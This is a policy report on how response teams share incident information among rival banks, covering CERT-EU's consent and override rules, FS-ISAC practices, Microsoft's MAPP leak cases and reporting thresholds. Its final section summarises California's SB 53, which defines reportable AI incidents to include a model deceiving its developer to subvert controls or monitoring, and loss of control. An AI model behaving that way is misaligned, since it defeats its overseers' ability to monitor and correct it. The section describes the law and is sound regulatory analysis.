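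The study group's remedy was a clause in the non-disclosure agreement under which the client agrees beforehand that the expert organisation will not, in principle, be liable for sharing de-identified technical information about an attack. The expert organisation can then warn others without asking the client again. METI adopted the model clauses and a guide to de-identification on 11 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert.

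Under such a clause, the bank keeps control of its name but not of the technical details. It also agrees without knowing what its next incident will look like. This is a disadvantage, but it may make agreement possible. Before any incident, each of the five banks can expect to receive more warnings than it supplies. After an incident, the victim sees only the disadvantages of reporting. A bank that would refuse to share after an incident might therefore have signed willingly a year earlier.

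Consent allows the team to share information but need not oblige it to. A draft of the Swiss Confederation's cybersecurity ordinance let registered companies decide whether, and to whom, the federal cybersecurity office could pass their information, except where the law already provided for sharing. Under the published ordinance, the office still decides whether to publish information that a company has released. So the team can hold back a warning it considers wrong or useless, even if the bank is happy for everyone to read it.

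### The rules for CERT-EU

The most explicit written model is the European Union's Regulation 2023/2841, which governs CERT-EU. CERT-EU served 90 EU bodies in June 2024, according to TF-CSIRT's profile of the team, *CERT-EU*. The regulation separates an incident's details from the victim's identity and sets different conditions for different recipients.

| Recipient | Details that do not identify the victim | The victim's identity |
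|---|---|---|
| Member states' response teams (Article 17(3)) | CERT-EU must share relevant details without asking | Consent, earlier publication by the victim, or an override |
| Other EU institutions (Article 20(3)) | No consent needed | Consent only, but the victim must give reasons for refusing |
| Companies, outside experts and other partners (Article 18(3)) | Consent and a non-disclosure arrangement, solely for analysing the incident | The same conditions |

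Suppose an intruder breaks into an EU agency. Article 17(3) requires CERT-EU to send the relevant details to national teams without undue delay if these would help detect similar attacks or analyse this one. CERT-EU must protect personal data, but it does not need the agency's authorisation. If the details would reveal that the agency was the target, however, the agency must consent or have already made the incident public itself, so a rumour in the press would not be enough.

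The remaining possibility is the override. CERT-EU may reveal the agency's identity against its wishes if this "would increase the probability that incidents elsewhere would be avoided or mitigated". Before it can do so, it has to go through these steps:

1. CERT-EU writes to the agency and explains clearly how disclosing its identity would help to avoid or mitigate incidents elsewhere.
2. The Head of CERT-EU explicitly asks the agency to state, within a set time, whether it consents.
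3. The Head also tells the agency that he or she reserves the right to disclose the information without its consent.
4. If the agency does not consent, the Head has to endorse the decision to disclose.
5. CERT-EU informs the agency before it discloses anything.

Recipients sometimes need the name of the breached agency because many EU bodies have computer systems connected to those of national governments. If the intruder could have used such a connection, a ministry needs to know which agency to disconnect from, and a list of suspicious addresses will not identify that agency.

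The procedure is careful, but the test is loose because any increase in the probability seems to be enough, and Article 17 does not require the Head to weigh it against the harm to the agency. The article also sets no minimum time for the agency to answer and provides no appeal. The override requires only that the agency has not consented, so an agency that ignores the letter is probably in the same position as one that refuses.

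However, the override only lets CERT-EU name the agency to the member states' teams, not to other EU institutions. This seems odd, since those institutions may be equally exposed. If an incident meets Article 21's test of seriousness, the institution must itself notify the national authorities in its host country within 24 hours. The override therefore matters mainly for less serious incidents and for teams in other countries.

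The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, added the override during negotiations. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the negotiating positions side by side. The Commission and the Parliament both wanted to make the victim's consent a strict condition for revealing its identity to national teams. The Council also changed the Commission's "may exchange" to "shall", which made it a duty to share other details. It had an obvious interest in both changes because the member states' teams would receive the information. The Council's version already required the Head's approval and advance notice to the victim, but the written explanation and the request for an answer within a set time appear only in the final text.

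Article 18(3) is much stricter, because the recipients may be companies, foreign bodies or individual experts. CERT-EU needs the agency's consent to give them any information about the specific incident, even if no one is named, and a non-disclosure arrangement or contract must be in place. Recipients may get the information only to contribute to the analysis. Article 18(1) lets CERT-EU exchange cybersecurity information without a confidentiality arrangement when the need is urgent and imminent, but it does not expressly remove the requirement for the victim's consent.

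Between EU institutions, Article 20(3) lets the victim refuse to have its identity disclosed but requires it to explain the refusal to CERT-EU. CERT-EU cannot override a refusal, even if the reasons are poor. Having to write down reasons may still discourage an institution from refusing out of habit, and CERT-EU may learn from them how to rewrite the warning so that the institution will accept it. During the negotiations, the Parliament wanted the power to obtain the victim's identity without consent, behind closed doors, for its own scrutiny work. Article 20 as adopted does not include this power.

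Article 20(6) also gives labels some legal force. The duty to share does not cover information visibly marked against further distribution, unless someone has explicitly allowed sharing with CERT-EU. If a security company sends the agency a warning labelled TLP:RED, the agency need not pass the warning to CERT-EU. The Commission had proposed a narrower exemption, for information from national security, intelligence and law enforcement services.

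The exemption could create a loophole if an institution could put restrictive labels on its own reports. The Council's draft referred to a marking by "the source of the information", but the final article doesn't specify who must have applied it. The regulation's preamble, however, refers to indications "by the source", which suggests that the exemption protects outsiders who supplied information in confidence, not an institution that wants to keep its own incident quiet.

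### What changes when the members compete

EU institutions are not commercial rivals, so if the agency's name reaches a national response team, the agency may face awkward questions but will not lose customers to another institution. The institutions also cannot respond to the override by leaving, because the regulation binds them and requires them to report serious incidents even if they object to what CERT-EU does with the reports. A bank in a voluntary group, however, can resign, or remain a member and stop reporting.

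Competition also makes it riskier to share details without the victim's name. An EU agency loses little if another institution learns how it has configured its file transfers, but a rival bank could use the same kind of description even without knowing for certain who the victim is. And with only five banks in the group, the four recipients have few candidates to choose from. Competitors that copied the CERT-EU model would need to let the team share far fewer details without asking, perhaps only the name of the software, the unsafe versions and the intruder's address.

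Choosing who decides on an override is also harder. The Commission appoints the Head of CERT-EU with the approval of two-thirds of a board on which the institutions are represented, and the Head does not compete with any of them. If the five banks put the decision to a vote, the other four could outvote the victim, and they would benefit from its information.

### Hard cases

Suppose the bank labels its report RED and refuses to let the team pass it on, although the team can see that the bank's four rivals run the same software. Under TLP, the team may not send them anything from the report. Under a contract like METI's, it could send them de-identified technical details at once. The result would be similar under the CERT-EU regulation, which requires the team to distribute technical details that help other institutions defend themselves.

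The team can avoid much of this conflict by asking the bank for permission to share less. The rivals need to know only that they should install a patch and block an address, not that there was a theft. The team can also ask the bank to let the software's maker warn all its customers, so that the warning does not come from the bank's own response team. But the warning may have to mention an unusual setting to be useful. If the bank is the only one of the five that uses that setting, the warning identifies it as the victim, and somebody has to decide whether the bank's refusal is final.

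The reporter and the affected organisation may disagree. Suppose the hosting company discovers the intruder and wants the team to warn everyone, but the bank objects. Under TLP, the hosting company is the source and chooses the label, so the bank has no say. The CERT-EU rules let the victim decide whether its identity is disclosed. Under either set of rules, the party that doesn't decide has little protection.

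Swiss law leaves part of this conflict to the contract between the two companies. MME's *Update to the new Information Security Act*, a guide from a Swiss law firm, explains that third parties may report incidents to the federal cybersecurity office, even anonymously, but remain bound by their contractual and statutory duties of confidentiality. A useful report from the hosting company could therefore breach its contract with the bank. In principle, the office may not publish or forward information that contains a company's data without consent, but the law allows it to forward identifying information in two exceptional cases. These amendments to Switzerland's information security law (*Informationssicherheitsgesetz*) have been in force since 1 April 2025.

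The fairest rule is probably that each party controls only the information that would expose it. The hosting company can release its own name and observations, the bank can disclose that it was the victim, and a passage that exposes both needs permission from both. The intruder may have copied payroll files from thousands of business customers, and getting permission from each would be hard, so the team should leave their data out of the warning.

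A disagreement between a researcher and the maker of a faulty product is different, because the product's other users remain in danger until the maker fixes it. The bill that introduced the new Swiss rules proposed that the cybersecurity office give the maker a reasonable deadline, after which the office could publish the vulnerability without the maker's consent.

Suppose one of the rivals had already found the intruder's address in its own logs when the bank's RED report arrived. FIRST's standard has no rule for this case. If the label covered the address itself, the bank could stop the rival from sharing its own finding just by sending it a report. It makes more sense for the label to cover only the copy the rival received. The rival should be free to share its own log entry, and a dated record would show that it had the entry before the report arrived.

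However, the rival may have learned something new from the report, even about a fact it already knew. It had already seen a suspicious address in its logs, and now it knows that an intruder used that address to steal files from another bank. The rival can tell others that the address appeared in its logs, but it needs permission to mention the theft.

Finally, a single log file in the bank's report might show both how the bank has arranged its network and how the hosting company protects its servers. If the team can separate the passages, each company can label its own. Otherwise, the stricter label has to apply to the whole file, and the team should write a new description that leaves out both networks. If either company had the right to release everything, it could reveal the other's secrets.

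The CERT-EU rules do not expressly address this problem either. Article 17(3) refers to "the Union entity affected" in the singular, although the regulation defines major incidents to include those with a significant impact on at least two institutions. The natural reading is that each victim decides whether its own identity may be disclosed. That does not work if naming one victim reveals the other, for example because people know that the two agencies share a payroll system.

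### Veto or override

The first argument for giving the reporter a veto is that the response team would not have the information if the reporter had kept quiet. The reporter also bears most of the harm from a careless disclosure and knows best what a competitor could infer from a harmless-looking sentence. A firm veto is easy to understand, even under the pressure of an incident. Without one, a bank has to predict how someone else will weigh its interests, and it may call its lawyers before it calls the response team.

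The case for an override is that the bank has little reason to consider the harm its silence does to others. If the four rivals stand to lose 50 million each and the bank would suffer a week of embarrassment, a veto lets the party with the least at stake in the next attack decide whether it succeeds. The rivals can't consent to a danger nobody has told them about, and their customers are even worse off.

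The usual objection to an override is that it may stop firms reporting at all. The repeated game in the previous section suggests that even a small chance of an override could be enough. In that game, a bank with an unusually embarrassing breach faced an expected loss of 3.6 from staying silent. Suppose the bank loses 2 by reporting in confidence, and 10 more if the team reveals the bank's name. It will report only if it thinks the chance of an override is below 16%. If its estimate is higher, it will stay silent even if the team never intends to use the power.

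Whether this makes an override a mistake depends on what a refusal would block. Suppose one reporter in five refuses consent. If a refusal blocks the whole warning, an override raises the share of warnings that get through from 80% to 100%, so it does more good than harm unless it deters more than 20% of reports. But suppose a refusal withholds only the name, and the technical details still go out. In the earlier example, a warning was worth 5 to the four rivals together. If the name adds 1, the average warning is worth 5.8 with a veto and 6 with an override. In that case, an override does more harm than good if it deters more than about 3% of reports.

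These figures are invented, and they assume that the reports an override deters are no more valuable than the rest. Those reports are probably the most serious ones, so the figures probably understate the harm an override does. The comparison still suggests that competitors should be readier to accept an override for a bare technical warning than for the victim's name. The CERT-EU rules similarly provide for sharing the details with national teams without consent, but require an override procedure to disclose the victim's identity without consent. Among rivals, overriding consent to disclose identity is much harder to justify, except where others need the name to protect themselves.

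A legal duty to report weakens the objection but does not remove it. EU institutions cannot lawfully hide a serious incident from CERT-EU just because they fear the override. They could still describe it in as little detail as the law allows, or lean towards judging it not serious. A company with a similar duty could do the same, and the team would lose the frank technical conversation that makes early reports useful.

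A middle course lets the reporter delay sharing but not prevent it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach for makers of digital products. When a maker reports that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, the national team that receives the report must pass it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, in particular at the maker's request, the team may delay this on justified cybersecurity grounds for as long as is strictly necessary.

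In CERT.at's *CRA Vulnerability Reports* (2025), Otmar Lendl of Austria's national team argues that good reasons to delay passing on a report are rare. If information is sensitive, the team can leave out what the recipients do not need and put a strict label on the rest. Lendl would accept a delay if a receiving team had a known security problem, or if the other teams already had everything they needed. He would not accept a maker's promise to publish its own advisory the next day as a reason, because makers have broken such promises too often. Lendl speaks for the teams that would receive the reports, and they do not sell competing products. A maker whose report went to its competitors would have better grounds to ask for a delay.

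For the five banks, the delay could be 48 hours, giving the victim time to close the hole and speak to its customers. The team would then send out the name of the software, the unsafe versions and the intruder's address. The victim could ask for changes to the text but could not stop its release, and its name would stay secret unless it agreed to be identified. Two days is a long time if the intruder is already inside a second bank, so the team would need the power to shorten the delay when it has evidence of another attack in progress.

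It is not clear how such a power would affect reporting. Article 17 does not require CERT-EU to publish how often it asks for consent, how often institutions refuse or how often the Head overrides them. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841* gives 8 January 2027 as the deadline for the Commission's first review of the regulation. A review that included those three numbers could show whether institutions became more reluctant to report after an override, but not whether competing companies would react the same way.

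## Need-to-know among rivals

Once the bank consents to the response team warning its four rivals, the team still has to decide whom to email at each one. Need-to-know is the rule that information goes only to people who need it for a defined task, and that they use it only for that task.

A team can follow the consent rule while breaking the need-to-know rule, or the reverse. Suppose the bank consents to sharing its report with "the four banks", and a rival's security chief forwards it to the sales director. The bank's consent covers this, but the sales director doesn't need the report for any defensive task. Suppose instead that the bank refuses consent, and an analyst on the team phones an engineer at a rival to pass on the setting that blocks the intruder. The engineer needs this to protect the rival's systems, but the bank never agreed to share it. To follow both rules, the team could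 get the bank's approval for a two-line warning and send it only to the people who run the file-transfer software at each rival.

### Named recipients

The simplest way to apply need-to-know is to address a report to named people instead of whole companies. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the report, independently of the others. If one engineer at each of four rivals reads it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. If ten people at each rival read it, the chance is about 33%.

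If a leak would cost the bank 10, the expected cost of reporting rises from about 0.4 with four readers to 3.3 with forty. In the repeated game described earlier, when the group caught one concealed incident in ten, sharing lasted only if a report cost less than about 2.4. Sharing would therefore last with four readers but not with forty. The 1% figure is invented, and real leaks are not independent, since colleagues talk to each other. The arithmetic also omits a deterrent effect of short lists, which is that each of the four readers knows the bank would have only four suspects.

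Each named person also needs a deputy, because people go on holiday and Tjaden and Floodeen's experiment showed how one silent recipient can stop a message. With eight readers, the chance of a leak is still under 8%.

The people on the list should not also set prices, design products or sell to customers. An engineer who learns that the first bank lost its customers' payroll files will still know this in a meeting about the rival's own payroll service. A large bank can keep these jobs separate, but at a small one the head of technology may also approve new products. The team can then limit the risk only by sending that person less information.

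### Splitting the report

Rapid7's *Maintaining information sharing balance* (2017) describes how SP 800-61, the incident-handling guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides incident information into technical information and business impact information. Technical information is mainly indicators, such as the intruder's address. Business impact information describes how the incident affected the organisation. The table applies this division to the bank's report.

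| Item in the report | Type | Who at a rival needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder's address | Technical | The analyst who searches the logs |
| The unsafe versions and the setting that blocks the attack | Technical | The administrator of the file-transfer software |
| The date the intruder first got in | Both | The analyst, to know how far back to search |
| The customers whose files the intruder copied | Business impact | Nobody |
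| The cost of the theft | Business impact | Nobody |

The response team itself may need the last two items to judge how urgent the case is, so the bank still has a reason to report them.

The date is harder to classify. Rivals can use it to decide where to start searching their logs, but anyone who also knows when the bank raised the alarm can work out how long its staff took to notice. The team could instead advise rivals to search from a somewhat earlier, round date, which serves the same purpose and reveals less.

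The division comes from the guide's 2012 edition, which NIST replaced in April 2025 with Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. According to *Updated NIST Incident Response Guidance SP 800-61 Rev. 3*, a summary by the software vendor Tandem, the new edition leaves out many of the old one's concrete recommendations. The division is therefore better treated as a useful working method than as NIST's current advice.

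### Limits on use and retention

A rival with a legitimate need to see a report can still misuse it. The operating rules of Australia's CI-ISAC (2026) forbid members to take "any competitive advantage" over each other from anything they obtain through it. The rule is clear but hard to enforce. If a rival starts advertising the safety of its payroll service a month after the warning, the first bank will suspect a connection but probably can't prove one.

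Access logs record who opened a report and when, so they can reveal that a sales director read it and give investigators a place to start after a leak. They can't show what a reader did with the information. The team could also give each recipient a slightly different version of the text, so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. This works for a written account but not for an internet address, which has to be the same for everyone.

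Limiting how long recipients may keep shared information reduces the number of copies that can leak later. A rival can delete the description of the break-in once it has checked its own systems, but it may need to keep blocking the attacker's address for months. A sensible retention rule would therefore set different periods for the description and the address.

Some of these conditions can be attached to the data in machine-readable form. FIRST, the forum of incident response teams, developed its Information Exchange Policy (IEP) because the Traffic Light Protocol covers only how far a recipient may pass information on. In its call for participants, FIRST complained that it was unclear what recipients may do with information, and said that the "commercially competitive aspects" of security information make this worse.

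Packt's *Information exchange policy* lists four types of policy statement in an IEP: handling, action, sharing and licensing. One handling statement covers whether recipients must encrypt the information when they send it on. FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (2017) calls whoever writes the policy the "policy authority". As policy authority, the bank could require encryption, permit recipients to block the intruder's address and forbid them to resell the data.

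FIRST published a machine-readable format for these policies in November 2019. *STIX 2.1 IEP2.0 marking definition*, a draft from the standards body OASIS, describes how to attach them to threat data in the widely used STIX format. A rival's software could then refuse to forward the bank's data without encryption. But the software can't detect why an employee is reading the data, so a machine-readable policy controls copying much better than competitive use.

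### How FS-ISAC does it

Many members of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing body, compete directly with one another. Its *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, combine most of these mechanisms.

The rules let banks and other financial firms use both the alert system, SHARE, and the chat platform, CONNECT. Companies that run security services for banks can use only SHARE. Vendors of security products can use neither, which presumably stops them from treating a bank's incident as a sales opportunity.

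Regulators and supervisors cannot access the member channels, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information, for instance to protect the regulator's own systems. An engineer at a central bank might therefore be allowed to read an alert that a bank supervisor at the same institution cannot. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks, regulators and supervisors.

FS-ISAC sends each alert to preset groups of members, which it can restrict by geography, membership tier or shared interest. It lists standing groups for insurance, payments, clearing houses, small community institutions and insider threats.

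FS-ISAC controls access to its alerts on SHARE more tightly than access to its conversations on CONNECT. Each firm's main contact decides which employees receive the firm's SHARE logins. Employees may not share a login, and the contact must report immediately when someone with access leaves. CONNECT has no limit on logins and is open to employees outside the security intelligence team.

Information without a label counts as AMBER, so a reporter who forgets to choose one still gets some protection. FS-ISAC's AMBER is narrower than FIRST's. A recipient may show the information to colleagues who need to know and to service providers under a duty of confidentiality, but "only as widely as necessary" to act on it. The recipient may not show it to clients. SHARE alerts also leave out the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to include it.

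Under the confidentiality terms, members may copy or use information they receive only as their duties, the law or the protection of their own organisation requires. They must return it when they no longer need it or when the source asks, unless they have a legal duty to keep it on record. A firm that leaves FS-ISAC remains bound by the labels.

The terms also settle a case that FIRST's standard leaves open, in which a rival had already found the intruder's address when the bank's report arrived. Under the terms, information is not confidential if the recipient can show that it already held the information lawfully.

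The rules are weaker on sanctions. They provide for expulsion and loss of the year's remaining fees only when a member breaches the competition rules, which ban talk of prices and sales plans, among other things. They name no penalty for breaching confidentiality, although the separate membership agreement may. Disputes that the parties can't settle go to binding arbitration, and neither side may disclose even the existence of a case unless both agree or the law requires it. This protects the victim of a leak from further publicity but also prevents other members from learning how often leaks occur. By contrast, Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms & Conditions* make compliance with the Traffic Light Protocol a condition of good standing.

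### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) shows what can happen when a member breaks such rules. Since 2008, it has given security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before Microsoft publishes the repairs, so they can prepare defences for their customers. Many of these companies compete with each other. Attackers could also use the details to exploit a flaw before anyone has installed the repair.

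In March 2012, code for attacking a Windows flaw became public two days after Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) reported that the code seemed to match information the company had given MAPP partners under a strict non-disclosure agreement. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security response centre. They linked the code to Microsoft's material but did not by themselves show which partner had leaked it.

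In May 2012, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had breached its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft expelled the company and tightened its controls. The announcement didn't explain how the breach happened or who received the material, so the public has only Microsoft's word for the finding.

In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a global hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

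The 2025 case concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), a participant in a hacking competition demonstrated the flaw in May, and Microsoft's first patch, in July, did not fully fix it. Attackers then hit around 100 organisations in one weekend.

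According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that Microsoft had notified MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first apparent exploitation attempts to 7 July, the day before the first patch came out, and attributes attacks to three groups based in China.

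Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the attack. The timing fits, and it rules out the first attackers having learned of the flaw by studying the patch. But they could have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone who knew of the competition entry. ProPublica also reported that a Microsoft engineering team in China had maintained SharePoint for years. That team is another possible source of a leak, though the report is not evidence that anyone on it leaked anything.

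Microsoft investigated whether MAPP had leaked but released no details of the inquiry when it announced new limits on access in August, according to SC Media UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access*. The suspected 2025 leak therefore remains unconfirmed, unlike the breach Microsoft announced in 2012.

The new restrictions, which took effect in July, did not depend on proving who was responsible. They applied to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, a Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These companies would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown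 is here*.

The programme's current rules, which Microsoft sets out in its answers to common questions, are slightly more generous.

| Tier | When partners receive details | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours before the repair | Companies with a legal duty to disclose vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours before | New partners without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days before | Experienced partners that share threat data |
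| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

Companies in the Entry tier still receive no proof-of-concept code. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu remain on Microsoft's partner list, so Microsoft restricted them but did not expel them as a group.

This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about a leak. A company that must tell its government about a flaw cannot keep the information within the programme, however honest its staff are. Withholding the code keeps back the part that would help an attacker most, and a six-hour lead leaves much less time for an attack than the two weeks between the first notification and the repair in 2025. But partners in the top tiers still get days of notice, so the new rules would do little about a leak from one of them.

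Microsoft also checks that partners use the information for its intended purpose. Thirty days after each monthly release, partners must report which flaws they built protections against, with data on how those protections performed. A partner that receives the details but builds no protections risks suspension. The five banks could do something similar with little effort by asking each recipient to confirm that it had searched its logs and updated its software.

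### Who gets left out

Sharing a warning with only a narrow circle can leave out organisations that are in danger, because the people who draw up the list don't know all of them. The response team may know of four rivals that run the file-transfer software but miss a credit union that bought it last month, and the credit union can't ask for the warning because it doesn't know there is one.

Small firms are especially likely to be left out, above all those with a single login to SHARE, where an alert may go unread if the only authorised reader is ill. The next two tiers get only three and four logins, according to FS-ISAC's chart for 2025. A small bank with the unsafe software needs the alert as much as a large one does, so access depends more on what a firm pays than on what it needs.

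Restricting security companies also affects their customers. Mei Danowski, a researcher who writes about Chinese cybersecurity, argued in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that it was reasonable for Microsoft to admit established Chinese firms with large global businesses if they were not under sanctions. Other experts in the article pointed out that Chinese security companies were willing to take part in offensive hacking. Both points can be true, in which case excluding a company makes a leak less likely but delays protection for its customers.

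One option is to release information in stages. Named engineers could receive the full technical details on the first day, all members' security staff once a fix exists, and the wider industry a few days later. A leak does less harm as more organisations install the fix. But if small firms are always in the last group, they are exposed for longest, so the delay between stages should be hours where possible.

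It is usually better to send everyone a brief warning and share the details with only a small group. FS-ISAC does something similar for American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion, which can choose to receive only the intelligence FS-ISAC considers critical to the sector. Those that choose this option can get urgent warnings, but they don't take part in the member platforms or see the discussions behind the warnings.

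The public warning about the five banks' software might name the product, list the unsafe versions and tell users to install the fix. Any firm running one of those versions could then ask the team for the intruder's address and the other technical details. The firm would have to state which version it uses, so requests made out of curiosity would be less likely to succeed. Organisations that discover their need late could still ask at that point.

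A bare warning works less well before a fix exists. Naming the product may prompt other attackers to look for the flaw, while users can do little except disconnect the software. In that case, the team might reasonably start with the narrow circle and warn everyone only when it sees the attack spreading. A bare warning also doesn't help a firm that doesn't know it is exposed. If an outside company processes the credit union's payroll files, the credit union may never have heard of the product, so the team needs to warn the outside company instead.

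## Significance thresholds and near misses

A response team can warn others only about incidents it hears of. A bank whose firewall happens to block an intruder has lost nothing, so its staff may see no reason to report the attempt. Whether they have to depends on the significance threshold, which is how serious an incident must be before an organisation has to report it or the team has to act on it.

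### Too many reports or too few

Without a threshold, a bank would have to report every suspicious email and every failed login. The team could not read all the reports, and the bank's staff would spend much of their time filling in forms. The bank's lawyers would also want to check each form, because a compulsory report is a formal statement to an authority.

The team will miss important events if the threshold is too high, and will struggle to find them among trivial ones if it is too low. For example, the five banks might have 1,000 security events a year between them, 20 of which would teach another bank something useful, while the team has time to study 100 reports.

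| Threshold | Reports received | Useful reports among them | Useful reports the team studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Loose, and the team picks reports at random | 500 | 19 | About 4 |
| Loose, and the team sorts reports first | 500 | 19 | 16 or 17 |

In the last row, the team takes a quick first look and discards four-fifths of the useless reports without losing any useful ones, which leaves about 115. The figures are invented, but they show that the same loose threshold can do much worse or much better than a strict one, depending on how well the team triages. A team with no capacity for triage should ask for fewer reports.

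### What a threshold can measure

The most obvious measure of an incident's significance is the harm it has already done, such as the number of payroll files an intruder copied. This harm is fairly easy to verify and hard to dispute. But by the time a bank can count the stolen files, the intruder may have moved on to a rival bank.

A threshold based on possible harm covers cases where an intruder has broken in but taken nothing yet. It also requires the organisation to guess what harm could have followed, and a bank that would rather not report can usually persuade itself that serious harm was unlikely.

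Novelty is a better guide to what others can learn. Other banks learn little from the hundredth theft through a well-known flaw, even if it is expensive, but may learn a lot from the first use of an unknown flaw. However, an attack can be new to a small bank and familiar to the response team. A novelty test also has to change as people come to understand each type of event.

Finally, a threshold can depend on whether the incident matters to anyone else. The flaw in the file-transfer software matters to four rivals because they run it too, whereas a flaw in a program the bank wrote for itself matters to nobody else, however much damage it does. The bank often can't apply this test alone, since it may not know what software its rivals use.

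### What a report is worth to the others

A report is worth *k* × *p* × *r* × *L* to the other members, where *k* is the number of them exposed to the same failure, *p* is the chance that each will suffer it, *r* is the share of those failures that a warning would prevent, and *L* is the loss from each failure.

Suppose five other organisations each have a 10% chance of losing $20 million to an incident. Without a warning, their combined expected loss is $10 million. A warning that prevents half of that loss is worth $5 million. If disclosure costs the reporter perhaps $2 million, the group gains $3 million overall. But the reporter pays the $2 million and receives none of the $5 million, which is the reason for making such reports compulsory.

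With the other figures unchanged, the report is worth its cost as long as *p* is above 4%. If confidential handling cut the cost of disclosure to $500,000, the break-even value of *p* would fall to 1%. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how well the team protects its reporters, and a team that leaks should demand fewer reports.

The formula does not include the harm already done. Whether the first bank lost $30 million or nothing, its rivals are equally exposed, so a report of a near miss can be worth as much to them as a report of a disaster. It may even be worth more, because a disaster often becomes public anyway, and a report then adds little.

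Past harm matters indirectly, as evidence. A successful theft proves that the attack works and shows roughly what it costs, whereas after a near miss the team has to estimate both.

The formula also leaves out the cost of responding to warnings. Suppose each of the five recipients spends $50,000 of staff time checking its systems, or $250,000 in total. If *p* is 0.1%, the warning is worth $50,000 to the group, so the group would lose money on it even if reporting cost nothing.

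Nobody knows all of these numbers when an incident starts. The reporter knows what failed, and the team has a better idea of who else is exposed. A workable rule would require the reporter to state only what it knows, such as whether the fault was in a product that other companies use, and leave the team to judge how many others are at risk.

### The European cybersecurity tests

The European Union's Regulation 2023/2841, which governs CERT-EU, uses both actual and possible harm. Under Article 21, an incident at an EU institution is significant if it meets either of these conditions:

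- It has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption to the institution or financial loss to it.
- It has affected, or is capable of affecting, other people or organisations by causing considerable material or non-material damage.

The European Union's *NIS 2 directive Article 23* (2022) applies almost the same test to companies in the sectors it covers. Its preamble suggests judging whether a disruption is severe by how badly the service suffers, how long this lasts and how many customers it affects. Neither law puts a figure on "considerable" damage. The word "severe" seems to apply only to the disruption, so on a literal reading any financial loss is enough, which would include nearly every incident.

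Both laws then require reports in stages.

| Deadline | What the organisation must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the significant incident | An early warning, saying where applicable whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the effects could spread |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available indicators of compromise |
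| When the team asks | An update |
| One month after the notification | A final report with the likely root cause, the remedies and any effects across borders |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead and completes the final one within a month of dealing with the incident.

The bank in the running example needed two days to work out how the intruder got in. Under this timetable, its early warning would be due before it knew this, and its notification would be due a day after it found out. The staged approach therefore avoids much of the problem the Frontier Model Forum warned of, in which a deadline is set as if the company had already found the root cause. According to the directive's preamble, the early warning should contain only what the team needs to know about the incident and what the company needs to say to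 get help. The team must then provide initial feedback, and advice if the company asks for it, without undue delay and within 24 hours where possible.

Crossing the threshold has consequences beyond reporting. Under NIS2, the authorities may tell the public about a significant incident, or make the company do so, if this is necessary to prevent or deal with such an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. They must consult the company first but do not need its consent. Under Article 21, CERT-EU, rather than the victim, must issue an alert if the affected system is knowingly connected to another institution's, so the duty depends on the incident's relevance to others.

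The duty to report covers incidents "capable of causing" enough harm, but it generally does not cover near misses, which the regulation treats separately. If an intruder gets into an agency's payroll system and the agency removes him before he copies anything, that is an incident, and the agency must report it if it could have caused enough harm. If a firewall blocks him before he gets in, it is only a near miss.

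Article 20 lets institutions report near misses voluntarily, and a voluntary report generally must not create obligations the institution would not otherwise have had. CERT-EU may deal with compulsory notifications first, so a busy team might leave a near-miss report until last, even though it could be more useful than a compulsory one.

### The tests for AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. As of December 2026, only the Californian and EU requirements are in force.

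The text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
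- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

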